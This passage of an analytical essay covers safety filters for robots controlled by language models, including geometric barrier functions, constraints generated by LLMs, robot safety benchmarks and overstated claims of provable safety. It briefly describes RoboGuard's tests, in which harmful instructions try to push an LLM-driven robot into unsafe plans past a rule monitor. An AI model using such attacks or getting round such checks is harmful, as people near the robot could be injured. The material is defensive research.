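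Labels can also change when the robot picks something up. If the mug stands on a shelf above the laptop, the arm is inside the forbidden column as soon as it grasps the mug. The robot then starts outside the certified set, and the theorem guarantees at best that the robot moves back towards that set.

Other hazards depend on information that the model lacks. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe a robot whose gripper is a simple clamp, so an off-centre object would rotate out of it. If the robot picks up a frying pan by the end of its handle, the pan can swing down even though the joint angles are as planned. Designers would have to add the pan's mass and centre of gravity to the model, along with a way to measure them. Sometimes the missing information is a past event. Sinha and colleagues mention a container whose lid someone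 loosened earlier. The lid may look closed, so the robot has to remember that it is loose to avoid lifting the container by it.

A third kind of harm develops after the motion ends. The arm lays a blanket on a space heater and withdraws, and h is positive from then on. Forward invariance has no time limit, so looking further ahead would not help. The filter predicts only x, which does not include the blanket's temperature. Stopping, the standard fallback, can even cause this kind of harm. If the arm stops while holding the blanket against the heater, its state counts as safe to remain in under the proof by induction.

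Pouring bleach or ammonia into an empty bucket can be harmless, but mixing them gives off toxic gas, so the safety of a pour depends on what was poured earlier. A plan-level filter could enforce "never pour ammonia into a bucket that contains bleach", and its check would work if the robot had poured the bleach itself. If a person poured it before the robot arrived, the plan contains no record of it, and the bleach may look like water.

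Finally, harm can depend on intent or authorisation. A robot's finger makes the same movement to switch off the electricity whether or not maintenance is scheduled that day. No sensor can measure permission, which exists only in a schedule or in someone's instructions. The filter would need a trustworthy record, and someone would have to decide who may change it. A guest's allergy poses a similar problem, because the robot can learn of it only from the guest or from a record. Intent is harder still, because people leave much of it unspoken. Someone who says "clean the kitchen" expects the robot not to mix cleaning agents but would not think to say so.

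A single task can combine several of these. In another of Jindal and colleagues' examples, a robot must avoid handing hot coffee to a child, so it needs to know how hot the coffee is and that the person reaching for the cup is a child.

### What the benchmarks measure

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 75 simulated tasks in five groups. Four groups test physical safety, such as moving around clutter or a hand that holds something. Each safety rule is a true-or-false condition on the simulated state, for instance that the robot keeps a margin from an obstacle, and any violation ends the episode.

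In the fifth group, on semantic safety, a model instead receives a picture and an instruction, and its score is the share of hazardous instructions it refuses. RoboBrain2.0-7B refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard, and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. Because the score leaves out harmless instructions, a model that refused everything would score 100%.

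The physical and semantic scores are separate, and we can infer little about one from a perfect result on the other. In one of the hardest groups of physical tasks, a conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene had no collisions and completed 87% of the tasks. The VLA π0.5 had collisions in 10% of episodes and completed 51%. Such a planner finds a path to whatever goal it receives, and its collision check does not test whether the goal makes sense.

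Cui and colleagues also looked at failed episodes and found that VLAs often made stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object, especially when several objects looked alike. They do not say how often this happened. In these simulated scenes the mistake only lowers the score. If a robot took the wrong one of two similar medicine bottles, the mistake could harm someone, and a collision check would still pass the motion.

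ASIMOV, a series of safety benchmarks from Google DeepMind's robotics group, tests whether AI models recognise physical danger. The 2025 version includes 319 written scenarios based on reports from hospital emergency departments. Jindal and colleagues, who describe this version, list falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning as the leading causes of preventable deaths in American homes. A rule about the distance between a robot and its surroundings would address few of these. But these accidents didn't involve robots. A heavy robot arm in the kitchen would add blows and crushed fingers, which geometric rules do address, so we can't infer from these accidents what share of robot accidents a geometric filter would miss.

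Another part of the benchmark gives a model a written physical limit of the robot, such as a maximum payload of 10 kg per arm, and asks it to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely handle. The models of September 2025 broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains for a newer model on following such instructions. The content of these limits matters more for geometric filters than the scores do, because a filter that works only with positions and joint angles has no information about payload, grip or centre of mass.

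The latest addition, ASIMOV-Agentic, moves further from geometry. It measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). None of these abilities is a condition on distances or speeds. The benchmark still leaves out some of the hazards above. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, it does not address what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site.

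### In defence of geometric filters

Engineers built geometric filters to prevent collisions, so it is unfair to fault the filters for not preventing allergic reactions. Even a robot that understood allergies perfectly would still need a way to avoid hitting people. AEGIS prevented most of the collisions in its tests. Sinha and colleagues, who want a much broader idea of robot safety, credit the older methods with strong assurances on cars, drones, four-legged robots and spacecraft.

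A stronger defence is that semantic harms often depend on physical states that a filter can constrain. Water usually has to be above or near the laptop to fall on it, the blanket has to touch the heater, and the metal cup has to enter the microwave. Brunke and colleagues' results show that existing barrier functions can guard such regions. The added rules need not slow the work down. In their user study on carrying bottles, people completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, while the share of time in violation fell from 5% to zero.

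Caution can also make up for some of the missing knowledge. A robot can treat every opaque mug as full and move slowly near people whatever it is holding. Hansen and Xu report that their model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. Beyond measuring distance, this rule requires only recognizing that a person is there, so it reduces the danger whether the robot is holding a knife, a hot pan or a heavy box.

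This defence works when the physical state that leads to the harm is unusual enough to forbid. There is rarely a good reason to put a blanket on a heater, so banning it rarely interferes with useful tasks. But a plate of peanuts reaches an allergic guest through the same positions as any other plate of food, so a constraint on those positions would also stop the robot from serving harmless meals.

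Robot developers can reply that the geometric filter is meant to work alongside other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes high-level reasoning about semantic safety and separate low-level systems for tasks such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, in that each is an imperfect barrier but together they help prevent accidents.

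Layering safety checks is sensible, but it adds protection only against hazards that more than one layer can stop. Suppose the semantic layer catches nine out of ten dangerous plans of every kind, and the geometric filter independently catches nine out of ten collisions. Only one in a hundred plans that would cause a collision gets past both. But one in ten plans that would spill water on a laptop without a collision still gets through, because the geometric filter has no rule against spills.

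## Can a language model or a learned model supply the missing constraints?

Nobody can write down every rule that a household robot might need, but a language model can answer questions about almost any pair of objects. It will usually answer no, for example, if asked whether a robot should carry a cup of water over a laptop. Several research groups have built filters that turn such answers into constraints and enforce them with the methods described so far. The proofs stay the same, but the fourth premise, that the constraint set is the one people want, now depends on the output of a model that makes mistakes.

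Some groups ask a language model for forbidden regions of space, and others ask it for temporal logic formulas. A newer approach trains a network to recognise danger in camera images instead of using written constraints.

### Rules as regions of space

The semantic filter by Brunke and colleagues, which kept a cup of water from passing above a laptop, gets its rules from GPT-4o:

1. A depth camera takes 50 to 200 images of the scene. Software cuts out the objects, merges the views into one cloud of points per object, and gives each object the best-matching label from a fixed list of categories.
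2. GPT-4o receives a description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper, the name of one other object, and a few worked examples. It answers whether a particular spatial relation between the two objects is unsafe. There are 12 possible relations, such as "above", "under" and "around".
3. Further questions ask whether the arm should be more cautious near each object, and whether it may rotate what it is holding.
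4. The software asks about each relation several times and takes the majority answer.
5. The software turns every unsafe relation into a forbidden shape with its own barrier function, like the column above the laptop.
6. Where the answer was "caution", the filter uses a flatter α. In one demonstration it replaced h² with h²/4, so the arm could approach the shape at only a quarter of the usual rate.

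For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o classifies holding the cup above the laptop as unsafe, the arm's motion as needing caution, and the cup as something the arm should not rotate. The first two answers enter the barrier condition. The third only switches on the penalty against tilting, and the theorem does not cover that penalty.

The theorem guarantees that the gripper stays out of the generated shapes if it starts outside them. If GPT-4o answers that a lit candle may pass under a balloon, there is no shape under the balloon. The balloon can then burst without contradicting the theorem.

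The format of the questions also limits the rules. Each rule covers the held object, one other object and one of the 12 relations between them. Whether it is safe to hold a bottle of ammonia above a bucket depends on what is in the bucket, which GPT-4o cannot determine from the label "bucket".

### Missed rules and needless rules

To measure the accuracy of this step, Brunke and colleagues wrote a reference set of more than 50 constraints. With a single prompt for all the constraints of a scene, the model found 78% of the reference constraints (its *recall*), and 29% of the constraints it produced were in the reference set (its *precision*). With a separate prompt for each pair of object and relation, recall rose to 99% and precision to 60%.

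A model with 99% recall can still leave many scenes with an incomplete set of constraints. If a scene needs 50 constraints and the model has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, it finds all of them in about 61% of such scenes (0.99⁵⁰) and misses at least one in the other 39%. Fifty would be a lot for one table, but a robot that picks up a dozen different things in a kitchen needs new constraints for each of them. As with perception errors, the share of incomplete scenes would be lower if the misses tended to occur together.

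The 99% is also uncertain. It is probably too high for new scenes, because the team adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on the validation data. The test was also so small that a model with a true recall of 95% would miss at most one of 50 constraints in more than a quarter of such tests. At 95% recall, 92% of scenes that need 50 constraints would be missing at least one.

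Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces only random errors. If the model gives a wrong answer one time in ten at random, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if it hasn't learned that a certain kind of battery burns when wet, it will give the same wrong answer five times.

Precision is low because most pairs are harmless. One demonstration scene contained 17 objects, which with 12 relations makes 204 pairs. Suppose ten of them are unsafe and the model finds nearly all of those. If it also flags just 3.4% of the 194 harmless pairs, it adds six or seven needless rules, and precision falls to 60%.

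Unnecessary rules reduce the robot's working space. Suppose each one forbids a column of space measuring 30 by 25 centimetres above a table of 120 by 75 centimetres. Each column covers a twelfth of the table, so six columns that don't overlap close off half of it. The robot may then have no permitted route to the sink.

Precision and recall both depend on the reference set, which contains only the hazards its creators thought of. A hazard that both they and GPT-4o missed does not lower recall, and a real hazard that only GPT-4o identified lowers precision. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably do better, but the theorem would still be about that model's answers.

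### Rules as logic

RoboGuard, the plan-level filter by Ravichandran and colleagues, starts from rules that are too general for software to check. In the main tests there were three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The robot stores its surroundings as a graph whose nodes are places and objects. A separate copy of GPT-4o reads the rules, the graph and the list of the robot's functions, and writes formulas for that particular place. If the graph contains a construction area, it might write

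G(¬goto(construction_area_1))

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". This copy of GPT-4o never sees the user's instruction, so a user can't talk it out of a rule. Its own instructions tell it to write as many constraints as safety requires, but not to be too conservative.

Software then checks the planner's steps against these formulas and replaces a plan that fails. The theorem guarantees a plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposed. Those specifications are the formulas that GPT-4o wrote. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether the inferred formulas match the designer's understanding of what is safe in that setting.

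The RoboGuard paper tested the system with instructions meant to produce harmful behaviour, in 210 simulated cases per condition. In the main comparison, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to 2.3%. In four harder versions of the test it was 2.5%, 2.9%, 3.8% and 5.2%, so two of them exceed the "below 3%" stated in the abstract. On a real wheeled robot, none of 35 harmful instructions succeeded, although a true success rate of 5% would give the same result about one time in six.

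RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. But these tasks, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, were far from violating any of the three rules, so they hardly test whether RoboGuard forbids too much.

Since the check against the formulas is exact, the remaining failures come from formulas that GPT-4o left out or got wrong. Rules about time caused some of them, and so did objects with more than one use, such as a hammer that could also serve as a weapon. Ravichandran and colleagues also measured how much the formulas depend on the way GPT-4o produces them. They removed its step-by-step reasoning, made its output more random, or did both:

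| How GPT-4o wrote the formulas | Unsafe plans carried out |
|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% |
| With reasoning, more random output | 4.3% |
| Without reasoning | 12.8% |
| Without reasoning, more random output | 25.7% |

The theorem holds for all four versions. It doesn't show whether a system lets through one unsafe plan in 23 or one in four, because that difference comes entirely from the formulas.

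### Formulas that people check or write

One remedy is to have an expert check the formulas, which experts find easier than writing them. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, by Yang, Raman and colleagues, a designer writes constraints in English, for instance that the robot must close the fridge if it has opened it. GPT-4 translates each constraint into temporal logic, and an expert verifies the translation. While the robot works, a monitor checks every proposed action and blocks any that would break a constraint. The planner then receives an explanation and has to propose another action.

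The team tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints. One set of constraints concerned the order in which the robot visits rooms, and the other also concerned objects.

| Setup | Safe, room rules | Safe, object rules | Completed, room rules | Completed, object rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner does not know the rules | 38% | 30% | 90% | 94% |
| Rules in the planner's prompt | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
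| Monitor, unchecked formulas | 84% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| Monitor, checked formulas | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Telling the planner the rules was not enough, at least with the 2023 version of GPT-4. The third row shows the effect of wrong formulas, which is rarely measured. Unchecked formulas made the robot both less safe and less useful than checked ones, since a mistranslated rule can allow unsafe actions and block ones the task requires.

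The 100% in the last row means only that the robot never broke a checked formula, and the designer may still have missed some rules. Checking also takes an expert's time. An expert can read ten formulas once, before the robot starts work, but RoboGuard generates new formulas when the graph changes, for instance when the robot discovers a person, so an expert would have to be available the whole time the robot is working.

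Another weakness of the monitor, according to *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026), is that a planner that gets approval for one step at a time can end up in a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. Their system checks the complete plan and, if the plan breaks a rule, asks the language model for another one. *SafePilot* describes the result as "end-to-end assurance", although the process begins with a language model translating the constraints into logic.

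In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez have engineers, rather than a language model, write the specification for a four-legged robot. Software computes a *shield* from this specification before the robot moves. The shield is an automaton that reads the sensors and the proposed command at every step and replaces any command that would break the specification. The language model that turns a person's words into commands has no access to the specification.

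The software computes the shield by solving a game in which the environment makes the worst moves that the model allows, so the shield has to look ahead. Suppose the speed on slippery ground may be at most 3, and the robot can change its speed by at most 2 per step. If any ground might turn slippery at the next step, the shield must never allow a speed above 5. This is the same distinction between constraint set and certified set as in the vase example, applied to a finite list of conditions instead of distances.

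Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 simulated scenarios of 1,000 steps each. Without the shield, there were 495 violations when the commands came from simulated human instructions, 560 when a language model planned the route, and 356 when that planner was also given explanations of the rules it had broken. With the shield, there were none in any of the three setups. The shield's check took about a tenth of a millisecond.

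The theorem predicts zero violations, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The shield enforces only the rules that engineers wrote, which cover speed, gait, slope and battery charge but not wet floors in a room with loose cables.

### When a correct formula refers to the wrong thing

The names in a formula have to be connected to objects in the room. An expert can confirm that the rule "never hold the cup of water above the laptop" has been translated correctly into logic, but the monitor also needs information, at every moment, about whether the gripper is holding a cup of water and whether a laptop is underneath it. Yang and colleagues took this information from the simulator, and they state that detecting every violation in advance requires perfect truth values. A real robot has to get them from perception, and this grounding can fail even when the formula is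 right.

Brunke and colleagues' system gives every object the closest label on its list, even if the object's true category isn't on the list. Suppose it labels a thin tablet computer "tray". GPT-4o then correctly classifies water above a tray as harmless, so nothing prevents the robot from carrying water over the tablet, even though every step after the labeling is correct.

RoboGuard can only write formulas about things in its graph. In one test, the graph contained no person at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot from driving into that person. This is sensible, but it means the rule "do not harm anyone" produced no constraint to protect a person until the robot had seen that person.

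A name can also cover less than people assume. In RoboGuard's formulas, "goto" followed by a place refers to the function call with that destination, and the function then looks for the most efficient path. Suppose the shortest way from the hall to the kitchen leads through a bedroom. The plan goto(kitchen) would take the robot through the bedroom and still satisfy G(¬goto(bedroom)), which only forbids choosing the bedroom as a destination. The function for inspecting an object also drives the robot to the object's location, so a rule against entering a place needs a second formula about inspecting the objects in it.

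The shield's sensors classify the ground only as flat, rocky, slippery or soft. If they classify wet tiles as flat, the rule about slippery ground does not apply, and the robot may gallop. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave uncertain perception to future work.

Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, mark this gap in their notation, with one symbol for the failure set in the person's mind and another for the set that the robot infers. The safety filter's proof concerns the inferred set. The person supplies the rule, for example "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape" or "don't drive over the expensive rug". An object detector finds the rug in the camera image and draws a box around it. The software projects the box onto the floor and adds it to the forbidden states, and a Hamilton-Jacobi filter updates its safe set,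 starting from the previous solution to save time.

A rug is a good test because its shape barely differs from the floor's and only its owner's wishes make it forbidden. Santos and colleagues vary the wording of the instruction ("carpet", "rug", "expensive rug") and compare the two sets by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. This measure does not distinguish between missing part of the rug and including bare floor. A region that covers half of the rug and no floor scores 0.5, and so does one that covers the whole rug and an equal area of bare floor. The first region lets the robot dirty the rug, while the second only makes it take a detour.

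### Filters that learn to recognise danger

Spills, toppled stacks and containers left on the edge of a shelf are hard to define with distances or formulas, but people recognise many of them at a glance. In a *latent safety filter*, a neural network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and the filter performs reachability analysis on these numbers instead of on positions and speeds. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* credits Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), among others, with latent safety filters whose failure sets depend on visual observations. Those earlier filters had fixed rules, while the paper's own filter also accepts the rule as a sentence.

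The underlying equation comes from ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Let h(s) be negative if the state s is a failure, and let V(s) be the value of a state:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over all actions of V(next state) }

Suppose h is the distance to a wine bottle minus 5 cm, and h is currently 8 cm. V is the smallest value h will take from now on if the robot does everything it can to avoid the bottle. If the best available action leads to a state where V is 2 cm, then V is also 2 cm here, because that is less than the current 8 cm. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a failure.

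No computer can solve this equation exactly for camera images. The filter therefore uses a network, called a critic, trained by trial and error in simulation to estimate the value of each action. The critic's input combines two camera views, the robot's posture and the sentence stating the rule, such as "avoid the milk box", all encoded by part of the VLA π0.5. An action can therefore get a different value under a different rule, even when the camera views are the same. If the proposed action scores above a small threshold, the filter passes it. Otherwise the filter samples up to 200 alternatives and, among those that score above the threshold, takes the one closest to the proposal. If there is none, it uses an action from a second network trained to choose safe actions.

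The tests used 50 simulated scenes for each task. The robot had to avoid one or two of three objects while it moved a block or wiped dirt off a table. A simple controller proposed the actions and ignored this rule. For the wiping task, completion is the average share of the dirt that the robot removed.

| Task | Filter's input | Episodes with collision | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | No filter | 76% | 100% |
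| Moving a block | Exact positions | 46% | 60% |
| Moving a block | Cameras | 46% | 40% |
| Wiping | No filter | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping | Exact positions | 48% | 9% |
| Wiping | Cameras | 72% | 6% |

The filter reduces collisions, but it also prevents much of the work. The results with exact positions are more worrying, because perception could not be at fault in those runs and the robot still collided in almost half of the episodes. In the wiping task, this may be partly because one critic has to handle every rule. Training a separate filter for each object reduced collisions in that task with exact positions to 18%, but that approach needs a new filter for every new rule, which the sentence was supposed to make unnecessary. On the other tasks, the general filter broke the rules less often than the separate ones, but in some of them it also completed less. When moving a block using cameras,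 for instance, the robot collided in 46% of episodes with the general filter and 56% with the separate filters, and completed the task in 40% and 54% respectively. In a stacking task with cameras, the robot picked up three coloured blocks in the prescribed order in 80% of episodes with the general filter and 74% with the separate filters, but never did so without a filter.

The filter responds to the sentence. In scenes with one forbidden object and one permitted object, the controller steered towards each in turn. In the block-moving scenes, the robot touched the permitted object 74% of the time and the forbidden one 26% of the time. When both objects were new to the filter, the figures were 60% and 52%, so it had lost most of its ability to tell them apart. In another test, the sentence named a coloured cube, but the scene contained only coloured cylinders. The filter still guided the robot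 to the right colour in order in 64% of episodes. The speaker may have wanted that, or perhaps the robot should have stopped and asked.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

Training the critic requires h, the judgement about which states are failures. The plan was to have a vision-language model judge this from an image. The team tested eleven such models on 250 images that contained a failure and 250 that did not, where a failure meant that something had disturbed an object the robot was supposed to leave alone. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the harmless images. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% of the failures but misclassified 64.4% of the harmless images as failures. Five models recognised fewer than one failure in ten.

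The team concluded that these models were not reliable enough and used the simulator's exact distances instead. The collision rates above therefore come from a filter that learned from perfect labels, and a real kitchen has no simulator to provide them.

Suppose someone used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 anyway and solved the reachability problem exactly. The theorem would hold, but it would guarantee only that the robot avoids every state the model classifies as a failure. If the test images are representative, the permitted set would include 43.6% of real failures. The filter may even steer the robot toward them, because it searches for actions that lead to high-scoring states and can't distinguish safe states from those the model misclassifies as safe.

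False alarms also matter, especially when failures are rare. If 100 of every 1,000 scenes are failures, this model flags 56 of them and 43 harmless scenes. If only ten are failures, it flags five or six of them and about 48 harmless scenes, so nine out of ten alarms are false. A careful planner makes failures rarer, so most of the filter's interventions are then unnecessary.

A learned critic leaves a second gap in the guarantee because, even if h is right, the network only approximates the solution of the equation, and nothing bounds its error. The paper states that the filter does not guarantee that the robot obeys the sentence. All of the paper's control tasks involve avoiding or choosing objects, so whether such a filter could learn to prevent a spill is still an open question.

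### Coverage against certainty

The argument for generated constraints is that they can raise *hazard coverage*, the share of identified hazards that some enforced constraint represents. Suppose people have identified 50 hazards in a kitchen, and engineers have time to write correct rules for only 20 of them, so coverage is 40%. If GPT-4o finds 99% of the hazards, as it did in Brunke and colleagues' test, coverage rises to 99%. For the 30 hazards that would otherwise have no rule, a rule that is missing one time in a hundred is a large improvement, so the lack of a proof is not by itself enough reason to reject generated constraints.

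However, replacing written rules with generated ones would be a mistake, because a model that misses 1% of hazards would do worse than the written rules on the 20 hazards they already cover correctly. Designers can enforce both sets. They can also have a person review the model's output, which catches needless rules more easily than missing ones. In the scene with 17 objects, a reviewer could check the 16 or 17 pairs that the model flagged and delete the needless rules in a few minutes. To find a missing rule, the reviewer would have to read the nearly 190 answers in which the model labeled a pair harmless, and repeat this for every object that the robot might pick up.

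Adding rules can also weaken existing ones. Suppose an arm is holding a cup of water, and a person's hand approaches from the right at 0.3 m/s. The hand is 15 cm away and the written rule requires 10 cm, so h is 0.05. With α(h) = 2h, the arm has to move left at 0.2 m/s or more. But a generated rule forbids the arm from entering a column 5 cm to its left, and the same condition limits its approach to 0.1 m/s. No command satisfies both rules, so the sixth premise fails and the theorem no longer guarantees that the arm will keep its distance from the hand.

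The designers can avoid this by deciding in advance that written rules override generated ones. The filter then treats the column as a strong preference, much as Brunke and colleagues treat tilting, and the arm moves left at 0.2 m/s. If the generated rule was needless, overriding it does no harm. If there is a laptop under the column, the robot risks spilling water on it to avoid hitting the hand, which is what most people would want. But the theorem then covers only the written rules.

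## How do claims of provable safety mislead?

The theorems described so far are correct, and the papers that prove them state their main premises. But many readers learn about a guarantee from an abstract, an introduction or a comparison table, which often leave the premises out. In four of the papers, the wording goes well beyond the proof:

| Paper | Wording | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|
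| Hafez and colleagues | "ensuring safe operation in dynamic and unpredictable environments" | The robot avoids obstacles that stand still and that it senses instantly and completely |
| Hu and colleagues, on AEGIS | "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees" | The gripper avoids one chosen obstacle if the fitted ellipsoids enclose both |
| Brunke and colleagues | "guarantees semantic safety" | The gripper stays out of the generated shapes if it starts outside them |
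| Ravichandran and colleagues, on RoboGuard | "To ensure the safety of LLM-enabled robots" | The plan satisfies the formulas that GPT-4o wrote |

All four teams also state limits. Hafez and colleagues write that they assume static obstacles, and refer readers to other methods for moving ones. Hu and colleagues say in their discussion that AEGIS does not avoid every collision because of perception errors and the unguarded parts of the arm. Brunke and colleagues say their results cover the constraints that their own software generated. Ravichandran and colleagues are the most careful, since their abstract gives a measured failure rate and doesn't mention a proof. A reader can work out what a paper proves by reading all of it closely, but a person choosing a robot for a care home may see only a sentence from the abstract.

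### How the conditions get lost

Hafez and colleagues write in their abstract that reachability analysis "ensures all possible system trajectories remain within safe operational limits". "All possible" covers whatever the language model proposes and any noise within the assumed bound, but not a person walking into the robot's path, because the theorem assumes that obstacles stand still. A reader picturing a corridor full of people would naturally think that case was included.

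Another reason the paper's introduction gives for the filter is that robots run by language models may fail to recognise hazards missing from the training data. The filter helps when the language model overlooks a box, but only if the sensors have reported it. The theorem assumes that the sensors report every obstacle, so it assumes away part of the problem that the introduction describes.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, offer a precise way to describe this. An *abstract guarantee* is a property of a model and the data behind it. An *operational guarantee* is a property of a real machine in its real surroundings. They connect the two as follows:

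abstract guarantee holds, and assumptions hold ⇒ operational guarantee holds

An abstract that omits the assumptions presents an abstract guarantee as an operational one.

Li and colleagues also extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. They labelled each assumption by its subject, giving some several labels. Models accounted for 53.8% of the labels, while sensing and perception together made up only 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception had a smaller share among the assumptions behind safety guarantees than among those behind feasibility or performance guarantees.

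They conclude that many papers rely on accurate sensing without saying so. The count doesn't fully establish this, because some of the 104 papers may concern systems that barely depend on perception. But if the conclusion is right, adding the stated conditions to every abstract would not be enough, because some papers leave conditions out entirely.

The language in surveys can be even more hopeful. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes formal methods as a promising way to turn opaque robot policies into "transparent, reliable, and trustworthy solutions ready for real-world deployment". "Promising" is a fair hedge, but the sentence doesn't mention cameras, floors or loads.

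### Two meanings of "safe"

In control theory, a robot is safe as long as its state stays in a chosen set, whereas in everyday speech it is safe if it is unlikely to hurt anyone or break anything. Gao and colleagues use a definition between the two, keeping risks "within stated limits", which raises the question of who set those limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that they mean the broader sense common in AI, not the strict sense of formal methods, a clarification that few papers on robots include.

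Brunke and colleagues define their "semantically safe set" as the gripper positions outside every shape that the software built from GPT-4o's answers. The invariance theorem applies to this set, and their stated aim is a filter that "guarantees semantic safety". That claim follows from the definition, but it means only that the gripper will stay out of certain shapes. Readers could mistake the phrase "semantic safety" for a promise that the laptop will stay dry.

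The paper's abstract presents two common-sense constraints that the filter should respect when handling a cup of water: not moving it above a laptop and not rotating it. The filter enforces the first as a hard constraint but only discourages violations of the second through a penalty. A reader of the abstract can't tell that the theorem covers only the first.

AEGIS's theorem avoids the ambiguity of "safe" by naming the harm in its conclusion that the gripper "will not collide with the obstacle". RoboGuard's theorem uses the word "safe" but qualifies it with "as determined by the safety specifications", so a reader can at least ask whether the specifications are any good.

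### Zero violations of the filter's own rules

Brunke and colleagues report that their semantic filter broke no rule in any of 40 trajectories. They scored it against the same rules it enforced, so the scoring also left out any rule GPT-4o had missed. If GPT-4o had produced no semantic rules, the filter would still have scored zero violations.

Unnecessary rules inflate the semantic filter's advantage in such a comparison. Suppose an arm with a geometry-only filter spends 10% of its time holding water above a laptop and another 20% holding it above a closed metal toolbox. If the only rule forbids holding water above the laptop, the arm is in violation 10% of the time. If the language model adds an unnecessary rule about the toolbox, the arm is in violation 30% of the time. With the semantic filter there are no violations in either case, so its apparent advantage triples, although the laptop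 is no safer.

The proof assumes continuous correction, but the real filter ran 45 times a second on a physical arm, so the zero is evidence that, on those 40 trajectories, the software found permitted commands in time and the arm followed them closely enough. This tests the implementation but doesn't show whether any constraints were missing.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS differently. They counted collisions by what happened to the obstacle in the simulator, not by the ellipsoids that the filter uses, so their count can reveal a wrong ellipsoid. They found collisions in almost a third of the full-motion episodes. The two teams measured different things and the test of AEGIS was harder, so ranking AEGIS far below a filter with zero violations would be misleading.

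Hu and colleagues also include a check of the weaker kind in the same paper. They plot h as the arm passes an obstacle, note that it stays positive, and conclude that the solver is "reliably translating semantic perception into physical safety". The plot confirms that the solver enforces the inequality, but the filter calculates h from the fitted ellipsoids. If the software had trimmed the neck from its model of a bottle, h could stay positive while the gripper hit the neck.

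RoboGuard's main test also doesn't depend on its formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues started from seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander, and counted how often attackers could make the robot carry them out. The few attacks that succeeded therefore exposed faults in the formulas, which the theorem takes as given.

### From one component to the whole robot

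Hafez and colleagues compare three systems in a table whose "Formal safety guarantee" row reads "Yes" for theirs and "No" for the other two. They limit this comparison to "the safety filters alone" in the accompanying text, but the columns stand for whole systems, including the planner. The proof concerns the filter and holds for a robot that meets its assumptions, which the "Yes" doesn't show.

A row like this can also rank systems in the wrong order. AEGIS would get a "Yes". Agarwal's filter, which guards more of the arm, would probably get a "No" because Agarwal presents its results as empirical. Yet in Agarwal's tests with cameras, that filter had fewer collisions than AEGIS.

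A claim of provable safety can mislead by naming a larger system than the one the proof covers. RoboGuard's theorem is about the "control synthesis module", which compares a plan with the formulas. Right after the proof, Ravichandran and colleagues write that "our architecture" admits a guarantee on safety. But the architecture also includes the language model that writes the formulas and the map that it reads, and the theorem covers neither. Similarly, Hu and colleagues say that AEGIS ensures "safe robotic operation", but its proof covers the gripper and not the elbow.

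To prove something about the whole robot, engineers would have to show that each part meets the assumptions of the next. The perception software would need a proven error bound no larger than the one the filter allows for, and the motor controller would have to follow the filter's commands to within a proven tolerance. Proving one of these is a useful start, but the word "system" in a claim suggests that all of them have been proven.

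### Do assurances make people less careful?

Misleading wording matters more if people act on it. Anti-lock brakes work much like a safety filter, changing the driver's command when the wheels are about to lock. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?*, compared cabs with and without them in a Munich taxi fleet. The fleet had 747 accidents during the study, and the cabs with anti-lock brakes were involved no less often than the others. Observers who rode along on 113 trips, without knowing which kind of cab they were in, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns and kept to their lanes less accurately.

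Larger data sets give more favourable results for anti-lock brakes. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, estimated that the brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans in the United States. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, because more vehicles ran off the road while fewer hit pedestrians or other vehicles. Crash statistics can't show how much of this came from bolder driving, but a protective device can be worth having even if it changes behaviour.

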